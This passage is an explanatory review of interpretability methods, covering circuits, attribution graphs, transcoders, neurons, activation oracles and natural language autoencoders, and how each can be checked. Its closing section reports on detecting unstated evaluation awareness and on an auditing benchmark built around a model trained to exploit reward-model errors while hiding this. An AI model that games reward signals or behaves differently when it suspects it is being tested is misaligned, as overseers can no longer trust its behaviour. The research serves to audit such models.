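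They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that might implement each one. They accepted a match only if swapping the values of its intermediate steps always changed the network's output as it would change the algorithm's. They found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, at least up to four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations than the logic-gate networks, but nobody has shown this.

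Some of this variety is not very troubling, because circuits only had to give the right answer to pass, which is close to testing faithfulness alone. If a network has two routes to an answer, a circuit with either one passes, but a complete circuit would need both. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only in connections that do nothing. Stricter tests should therefore reduce the number of circuits. They would do less to narrow down the hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either.

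Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, and different methods find different ones. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two attribution methods on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B over ten tasks, taking the top 200 connections from each. On average, the connections on both lists made up 42% of all those on either list, compared with the 6% or less expected by chance. This means that roughly 118 of each 200 were the same, while about 80 on each list were not chosen by the other method. The disagreement may reflect real redundancy in the models or errors in the methods. A provably correct circuit could settle this, but *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain one.

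Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control what the model does. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues interpret part of the dispute over the subspace illusion in these terms, with one side asking whether a direction is the model's real mechanism and the other asking whether it works.

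The reply is partly right, but two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, while two circuits may have agreed only on the prompts someone tested. The circuits may well differ on a sentence that repeats both names, or after an ablation. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour also needs to find every route that produces it, so a circuit that predicts the behaviour perfectly may still be the wrong thing to remove.

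A practical approach is to look for a competing circuit by running a second discovery method, or the same method on a different sample of prompts. If both circuits pass, the next step is to search for a prompt or a knockout on which they predict different outputs, and compare those predictions with the model's actual output. If no such case turns up, the connections that both circuits share are safer to report than the rest.

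## Building and checking attribution graphs

The circuits in the last section consist mostly of whole attention heads and MLPs. Each of these can do many unrelated jobs, so even a correct circuit doesn't show which concepts its parts handle. An attribution graph instead uses learned features, which are much smaller and can be given names, at least tentatively. It also covers one prompt rather than a whole task.

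Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), mainly on an 18-layer research model. Lindsey and colleagues then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

### A stand-in for the MLPs

The graph describes a transcoder rather than the model's own MLPs. A transcoder is a second network that learns to produce an MLP's output from its input using only a few active features at a time. Because it imitates the MLP's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an existing activation, researchers can measure how one feature affects the next without going through the MLP's nonlinear step.

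In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the vector of feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the approximation of the MLP's output. The matrices E and D are learned, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training balances accuracy against sparsity, as it does for a sparse autoencoder.

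The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For the 18-layer model, the figures were 10 million features, 88 active per token and an error of 11.5%.

Training a cross-layer transcoder for an open model takes a manageable amount of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion version. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library, reports training one for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Many users can start from existing transcoders, since a survey on Neuronpedia lists a library that supports Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, among others.

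### From a prompt to a graph

With a trained transcoder, the procedure for one prompt is as follows.

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns, the sizes it divides by in each rescaling step, and its MLP outputs.
2. Compute the transcoder's features. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the rescaling sizes fixed. The effect of one feature on the input to another is now exactly linear.
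4. Compute these effects, working backwards from the output. An effect is the source feature's activation times the weight that connects it to the target.
5. Prune the graph. The default keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of connections about 500-fold.
6. Label the remaining features from the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote, and group similar ones by hand.

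For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the finished diagram shows Dallas features promoting Texas features, and "capital" features promoting a group of features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both routes lead to "say Austin" features.

Some made-up numbers show how the graph assigns influence. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 2.4 from Texas (an activation of 4 times a weight of 0.6), 1.6 from "say a capital", 0.6 directly from Dallas and 0.4 from an error term. The total is 5.0, so Texas contributes 48% and Dallas directly contributes 12%. If Dallas also supplies 70% of the input to Texas, its total share, including its influence through Texas, is 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.48, or about 46%.

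The method takes absolute values before it computes the shares, so a feature that pushes strongly against "Austin" also counts as influential, and pruning keeps it. Readers of the graph therefore also need to check the sign of each connection.

### Whether the stand-in gives the same answer

The first check is to run the model with the transcoder in place of the MLPs and without the error terms, and see whether the top token stays the same. In the 18-layer model, it stayed the same on about 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, on many prompts the features alone don't produce the answer the graph is meant to explain. Small errors build up because each layer receives the imperfect output of earlier layers.

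This test should leave out the error terms. They are defined as the amounts the stand-in misses, so with them and the frozen attention patterns, the stand-in always reproduces the original output exactly, and the match is not evidence for the graph.

A match without error terms is better evidence, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that it still tests only behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues accept this, and note that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a function that differs from the model's on unusual prompts.

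### How much influence comes from error terms

An error term has no inputs and no readable meaning, so any influence from one is unexplained. Two scores measure how much of the graph this affects. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines completeness as the share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error terms, averaged over all nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the answer. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms.

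The replacement score is stricter than completeness. Suppose there are three steps from the prompt to the answer, and at each step 20% of the input comes from error terms. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51.

| Transcoder | Prompts | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 18-layer model | One example | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Separate one per layer, same model | Same example | 0.37 | 0.78 |
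| Best design in *Cross-Layer TopK* | 100 | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| *CLT-Forge*, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | Not one fixed set | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

The rows come from different models and texts, so only the first two are directly comparable. Their completeness scores are almost equal, and most of the difference between their replacement scores probably comes from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Keeping 80% at each step gives 0.60 after 2.3 steps, and keeping 78% gives 0.40 after 3.7 steps. Both results are close to the reported replacement scores.

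Shorter paths are easier to read but can be wrong. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged those steps into features at layer 1, and it did not show a section where Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. If the original model also takes these steps, the graph with the shorter paths is less faithful to its mechanism. A researcher who picks a transcoder by its replacement score could therefore get a less accurate account of the path.

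*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found that both scores rose as conversations lengthened from two turns to six, but did not establish why. Scores should therefore be compared on the same prompts.

People also usually look at a smaller graph than the one whose score was published. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, completeness was 0.87 for a pruned graph of 236 nodes, 0.70 for the 55 nodes left by the default pruning, and 0.58 for 27 nodes. The simplified diagrams in the case studies are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues don't score them because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as "this is a maths problem".

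Some tools use the same names for a different calculation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes Neuronpedia versions in which only features that someone has put into a labelled group count as explained.

An average can also hide errors concentrated in one part of the graph. In one test, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what triggered the refusal. Whatever the overall score, it is worth checking that the step of interest doesn't get most of its input from error terms before relying on a graph.

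### Suppressing features in the original model

The two scores describe the stand-in, so a graph remains a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it by intervening on that model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the change in the features downstream. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. This is fairly good agreement, but both quantities ignore sign, so the correlation doesn't show how often a feature went up when the graph implied a decrease.

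They also made the same small changes in the stand-in (with its error terms) and in the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The match got much worse over further layers, so a claim about two neighbouring steps in a graph is safer than a claim about a long chain. The largest transcoders did slightly worse than smaller ones, even though they reconstructed activations better.

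Interventions on the Dallas prompt changed the model's output as the graph predicted. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give answers that weren't capitals. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some other replacements needed stronger interventions, mostly when the new place wasn't a US state.

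When experimenters change a feature to test an attribution graph, their method guarantees some of the agreement between the result and the graph. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the experimenters compute the changed MLP outputs once and hold them fixed up to a chosen layer. Before that layer, the direct effects of the change have to agree with the graph. For example, if the experiment holds layers 1 to 5 fixed, seeing a predicted drop in a layer 3 feature does not help confirm the graph.

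Depending on the layers involved, the drop in the Texas features after Dallas is suppressed may be weaker evidence than it seems. The later effects, on "say Austin" and on the answer, are the main test. Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the output as the most important evidence.

Experimenters also have a lot of freedom in how they intervene. They often push a feature to a negative multiple of its value instead of setting it to zero, and often pick the layer range with the largest effect. On the acronym prompt, suppressing the "say _A" group had only a minor effect at a strength of −1 but a visible one at −5. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to the group having only one feature, while another group had six. That may be right, but a strong enough push on almost anything could change the output.

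*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* includes a good control, which repeats each intervention on random features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number of features in each layer. Also matching the strength and layer range would address most of the concern that intervening on other features might have the same effect.

Predictions should be specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds 36 and 59 along two routes, one for the last digit and one for the rough size. When the experimenters suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself in the last place. If the model doubles the remaining digit in this way, suppressing the 9 should give 92, but it answered 91. Both results support a separate last-digit route, because the tens digit stayed the same. Only the first fits the more detailed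 explanation that the model doubles the remaining digit, and someone who had seen only that result might well have believed this explanation.

### How often a graph helps

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that the cases they published are successes. The estimate is their judgement of how often they learned something, not a measure of how often the graphs were right. It is still useful for planning, because it suggests that the method will probably fail for someone who has one important prompt to explain.

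Inaccurate feature labels are another source of failure. In the addition study, researchers could check every feature against all 10,000 sums, and they found that they had misread several when relying on example texts alone. They had taken a feature for "a 6 plus a 9" to mean "a sum ending in 5", because such sums often followed. A label can also be too broad for its feature. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve, so the label "say 'during'" would have been too broad for any of them.

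Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain models fully in terms of their components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) cites the need to monitor reasoning that models don't write down and to investigate real cases of unwanted behaviour.

### Why attention went where it did

The largest gap in the original method comes from freezing the attention patterns. A graph can show that a feature at "Dallas" affected the last position, but not why the last position attended to "Dallas".

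On some prompts, an attribution graph leaves out the step we most want to explain. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph links the first "Sally" to this prediction, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" earlier.

A multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War gave a similar result. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that was active after "(B)" in the question, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The researchers manually found three features that mark a correct option, and interventions showed that these were crucial.

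Attribution graphs that freeze attention patterns leave out how the model computes those patterns. The standard interventions can't reveal this omission because they freeze the patterns too. A simple extra test is to repeat the intervention while letting the model recompute attention. If the result changes a lot, the computation of attention patterns is part of the mechanism and the graph is missing it.

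*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover this step. An attention score is the product of one vector from the position that attends and one from the position it attends to. If each vector is a sum of features, the product is a sum with one term for every pair of features. In the Dallas prompt, a large term might pair "asks for a capital" at the last position with "Texas" at "Dallas". Kamath and colleagues use these terms to explain attention patterns and add the feature interactions to the graph. This is difficult because there are so many pairs, with 100 active features at each of the two positions already making 10,000. Several heads may also share the work, and then the terms for any one head could be misleading.

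*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead simplifies the model by training GPT-2 further so that most attention connections have no effect. Accounting for 90% of the influence between features then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. The resulting graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, whose attention patterns may have different causes from the original's.

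Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which the name of a well-known person switches off. Explaining why the model invented a fact requires knowing why those features were inactive. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". Such a comparison is useful for explaining why a model did *not* do something.

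### Neurons or learned features

All the problems with error terms come from using a stand-in for the model's neurons. Researchers used one because the neurons themselves looked unreadable. A neuron is one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP, and many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. One explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts than neurons and spreads each concept over several neurons.

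In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder with neurons whose weak activations had been removed. Both transcoders did substantially better on every measure, including how well a language model could describe the units.

In late 2026, three works argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In his October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes superposition itself. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units and estimates that about 90% of these units in Qwen3 32B have one main job. He calls the audits behind this estimate preliminary, and the figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still count.

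Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire later tested neurons in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6 35B-A3B (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). They first zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts on every token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Then they had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A judge that saw only the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the judge used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations, the simulation undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

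The simulation result is more convincing than the comparison with random text, which is an easy test. A description like "legal documents" would distinguish texts that activate the neuron from random ones even if the neuron responded only to one kind of contract. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests harder ones, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

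*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds "John" both for a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, and an automatic description of them doesn't mention "John", but adding "John" makes sense for both questions.

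In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron can still add different concepts on different prompts, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. Moving neurons' outputs to other layers showed that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly stood for related concepts.

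Shone and Dunlap's follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), is a more practical test. It reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The best argument for learned features is now about how many units are needed rather than what they mean. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the count rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. According to the post, Goodfire's figure also leaves out an MLP that runs on every token. With that MLP included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule.

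The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 235 features per token, compared with 286,000 neurons. The comparison is unfair to neurons, because the models differ and the features left a sizeable error, but these problems probably don't explain a thousandfold gap. Even if every neuron is readable, a person can't read that many for each token. A graph for one answer needs far fewer neurons, because most have little to do with that answer, but someone then has to show that the selection is good.

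*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built graphs from MLP neurons and from transcoder features on 30 prompts, allowing each the same number of active units. With 10 to 100 active units, one published family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but another type of transcoder did not. Many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", in the words of the paper's subtitle, so for those features the choice between neurons and transcoders matters less.

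### What the choice of unit changes in the checks

The first two checks are much less informative for graphs built from neurons. Keeping every neuron reproduces the model exactly and gives a replacement score of 1.0, but explains nothing. The score is therefore informative only alongside the number of neurons kept, and the neurons left out play the role of the error terms. A neuron graph should be reported with its score at several graph sizes, and a comparison with transcoders should use the same number of active units.

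Interventions are simpler with neurons than with transcoder features. A neuron is part of the original model, so an experimenter can switch it off directly, without working out how suppressing a transcoder feature should change the outputs of a dozen layers. Failures are also easier to interpret. If suppressing a transcoder feature has no effect, the graph may be wrong, the model may have backup mechanisms that compensate, or the transcoder may have split the concept among features that nobody suppressed. Using neurons rules out the last explanation.

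The connections between neurons are less exact, though. In most current models, a neuron multiplies two quantities, so its output isn't a simple sum of its inputs even when attention is frozen. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* handles this with backward rules related to those of the R-lens, which makes each connection an approximation. The 0.72 correlation that Ameisen and colleagues measured applies to cross-layer transcoders, so a neuron graph needs a separate test of whether its connections predict ablation effects.

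Labels need testing whichever unit the graph uses. Shone and Dunlap labelled neurons by using the J-lens to read what each neuron writes. If the lens favours some token on every prompt, that token can appear in the labels too, so a J-lens readout that agrees with the graph adds little evidence. Ablating a neuron and measuring the change in the labelled word's probability tests the label without the lens.

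## Checking written descriptions of activations

A lens returns single words, and the reader has to work out how they fit together. Several newer methods return whole sentences by passing an activation to a second language model, the describer, which describes what the activation represents. Given the activation at "sushi" in the sushi prompt, the describer might write "a Japanese dish, in a question about where it comes from".

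The main danger is that the describer is itself a language model. It learned in training that sushi is Japanese, so it could write this sentence even if the activation encoded only the word "sushi". It can also invent details that read as smoothly as correct ones.

### Patchscopes and activation oracles

The simplest method, *Patchscopes* (2024), is a form of activation patching. An experimenter runs the model under study, the target, on the sushi prompt and saves the activation at "sushi". The experimenter then gives the describer, often a copy of the target, a different prompt, such as one asking for the name of a country, and inserts the saved activation at one position in it. The describer's continuation, such as "Japan", is the readout.

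Generous scoring can make written descriptions of activations look more reliable than they are. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 31% on questions about countries' currencies under the usual practice, which is to insert the activation at every layer in turn and count a success if any of the outputs contains the right answer. The model scored 11% when the researchers took the activation from one layer and inserted it at one layer.

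Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead train the describer to answer questions about activations. The prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the describer's run, they add the activation v to the placeholder's own vector h, after scaling v to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v ÷ ‖v‖

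The oracle trains on about a million examples of three tasks. It answers questions about instructions the target received before a conversation, answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Training an oracle for Qwen3 8B took only 10 GPU-hours.

The best evidence for oracles comes from a test on 20 Gemma 2 9B models, each of which had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle's training didn't include the secrets, so it could hardly have got the word from anywhere except the activations.

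Oracles have weaknesses, though. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording of a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. An oracle can also use the question to guess an answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers from released Qwen3 oracles were too generic to check. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training but report only marginal gains in capability. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent, because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

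### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026. The describer writes a few short paragraphs about an activation without needing a question, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone.

1. Start with two copies of the target. Cut the reconstructor off at the layer under study, so that its output has the right form.
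2. Have Claude read snippets of text and guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Train the describer to produce these guesses from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the guess.
3. Take new activations and let the describer write several descriptions of each.
4. Let the reconstructor turn every description into an activation ĥ, and measure its distance from the original h.
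5. Use reinforcement learning to make the describer more likely to write the descriptions that gave the smallest errors. Train the reconstructor on the same descriptions, then repeat from step 3.

Both models therefore minimise

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. After step 2 the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

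The loss does not require the text to be readable. When the developers skipped step 2 in early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though the FVE rose. The finished method also penalises the describer for drifting too far from the style it learned in step 2.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description

Suppose the describer writes "Portugal" whenever an activation encodes Japan. The reconstructor can learn to turn "Portugal" into the activation for Japan, and the loss will be as low as if the describer had written "Japan". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general point that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

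*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5 7B by asking Claude for false statements in step 2. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, but a judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as true of the text. The normal autoencoder's share of true claims was also low, falling from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

Training does remove text that doesn't help the reconstructor. In another run, every description initially ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, and this disappeared within 100 training iterations. The sentence was the same every time, so it took up space without helping to tell activations apart. A false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training can leave it in.

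A small true part of a description may also account for most of its FVE. The last paragraph of a description usually quotes the final token correctly, and an autoencoder trained to write only that paragraph still reached an FVE of 0.67.

Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions could be used to identify the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) quotes Chalnev as saying this figure mostly confirms "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

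The loss can also fail to reward a true statement. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that when activations have length 1, the lowest possible loss for a description is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of all the activations that fit it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, so the lowest possible loss is still 2, the same as with no description.

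Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the text and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor must remove the noise. The information that the activation is horizontal then helps it do so. In their tests, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in false claims, though it can still reward unsupported wording.

### Whether the describer reads or guesses

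Li and colleagues compared describers given activations with the same model given only the prompt text. They averaged the scores over six kinds of factual question.

| What the describer received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, after training to read them | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations, through Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Prompt text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A describer may score well on such questions by recovering the prompt from the activations and answering from its own knowledge, so a good score doesn't show that it found the answer in the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to recover the prompt, then answered the questions from the recovered text. This worked about as well as the trained describer on most of the questions.

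They then taught target models facts about invented people. When people's countries fitted their names, a trained describer got the country right 72% of the time. When the experimenters shuffled the facts, so that the names no longer gave a clue, accuracy fell to 3%. With wholly invented countries it was zero. In a reversed test, the describer knew the invented people and the target did not. The describer still got 12 to 45% of answers right, although the target had no such knowledge to read. (Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.)

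The zero score doesn't prove that describers can only guess, because the activations may have held little of the information in a readable form. In a related test, even a linear probe got only 18 to 38% right. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did recover biographical facts that fine-tuning had put into a target model. But a describer needs to pass this kind of test before anyone can treat the general knowledge it expresses as the target's.

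### Tests for a description

**A text-only comparison.** The first check is to give another model the same text without the activation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) did this for three properties that a text reveals only indirectly: a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen3 8B answered more accurately from the autoencoder's descriptions than from the text. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen did not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the descriptions would have helped a strong reader less. The comparison should use the best reader available and several phrasings of the question.

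If a describer reads the activation, its description should change when the activation changes and the text stays the same. To test this, one could keep the sushi prompt but substitute the activation from the paella prompt, then check whether the description mentions Spain. A random vector of the same length is a useful negative control, because the describer may well write a confident paragraph about that too.

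Another option is to add a known concept to the target's activations and see whether the description mentions it. Bazzani and Mossing did this with 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3 8B. Their basic autoencoder, trained on layer 24, mentioned the concept more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. So if a description misses a concept, other layers are worth trying before concluding that the concept is absent.

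Lek and colleagues swap descriptions instead. Take the sentences "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge sees only a description and has to answer who lent the book. The score is

log(probability of the right answer with the right description ÷ probability with the other description)

A description that mentions only a loan scores zero. Across three models, the average score rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after step 2 to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred training updates. A score of 2.4 means the right description makes the right answer about 11 times as likely. So the describers pick up specific information, even as they make more false claims.

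**Checking claims against the text.** *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of claims about the theme from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. In one example, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or didn't support 76 to 93% of claims from four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models.

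Lek and colleagues also found that errors became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the error rate stayed roughly flat. The measures differ because Lek and colleagues' index also counts writing defects, but neither result suggests that more training will solve the problem.

Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes and put little weight on single details. This rule of thumb comes from claims about the text, which anyone can check, and it may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning. Checking claims against the text can also reject a correct intermediate concept. For example, "Japan" doesn't appear in the sushi prompt, so a strict judge could mark it as an invention.

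If the describer and reconstructor had developed a private code, rewording the description should ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the description, shuffling its points and translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so there is little sign of a code hidden in the wording. This doesn't rule out the "Portugal" problem, because a paraphrase would keep the false word.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted one claim at a time. Removing true claims worsened reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. One could instead replace "Japan" with "Spain" and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. A large effect would show that the reconstructor relies on the word, but the word could still be wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes claims easier to check by generating stories from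 a fixed template, so that the true content of every activation is known.

Editing a description can also steer the target model. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The experimenters changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the original activation. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change of direction.

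The second case is more convincing because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the reconstructor might produce a useful "mouse minus rabbit" direction from any two sentences about mice and rabbits. A good control would be to steer with sentences the describer never wrote.

### Results on evaluation awareness and auditing

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scored their autoencoders on five tasks with known answers, using three Claude models. Scores rose during training, but sometimes only slightly. On the classification task, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score rose from 83% to 86%. They point out that a model with the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these tasks are better for comparing autoencoders than for showing that autoencoders are needed.

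Written descriptions can also be used to detect when a model represents that it is being tested but doesn't write this down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) described the activations at 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. It flagged 26% of responses on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary user conversations.

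The describer might have recognised the benchmark, since some descriptions mentioned SWE-bench by name. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, but this also changes the text, so a describer that relies on the text would show the same drop. Steering is a better test. Adding a direction for "being tested" raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This shows the descriptions respond to that direction, although a rate of 26% doesn't mean the model assigned a 26% probability to being tested.

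The method can also miss obvious cases. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model wrote down its suspicions in more responses than the autoencoder flagged. Those suspicions were missing even from the descriptions of tokens right next to them.

The auditing benchmark uses a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic trained to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Its training included invented documents about 52 such errors, and it learned to exploit 47 of them while hiding this. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it found the underlying motive. Without access to the training data, agents with an autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools.

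This is a real improvement on a hard task, but the describer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights also held information from the invented documents. When a description mentioned the fictional study, that knowledge could have come from the activation or from the describer's own weights. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only needs a good lead, but it does matter for a claim about that particular activation.

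The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models, while those from one trained just before the midpoint did. When agents could search the pretraining documents, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

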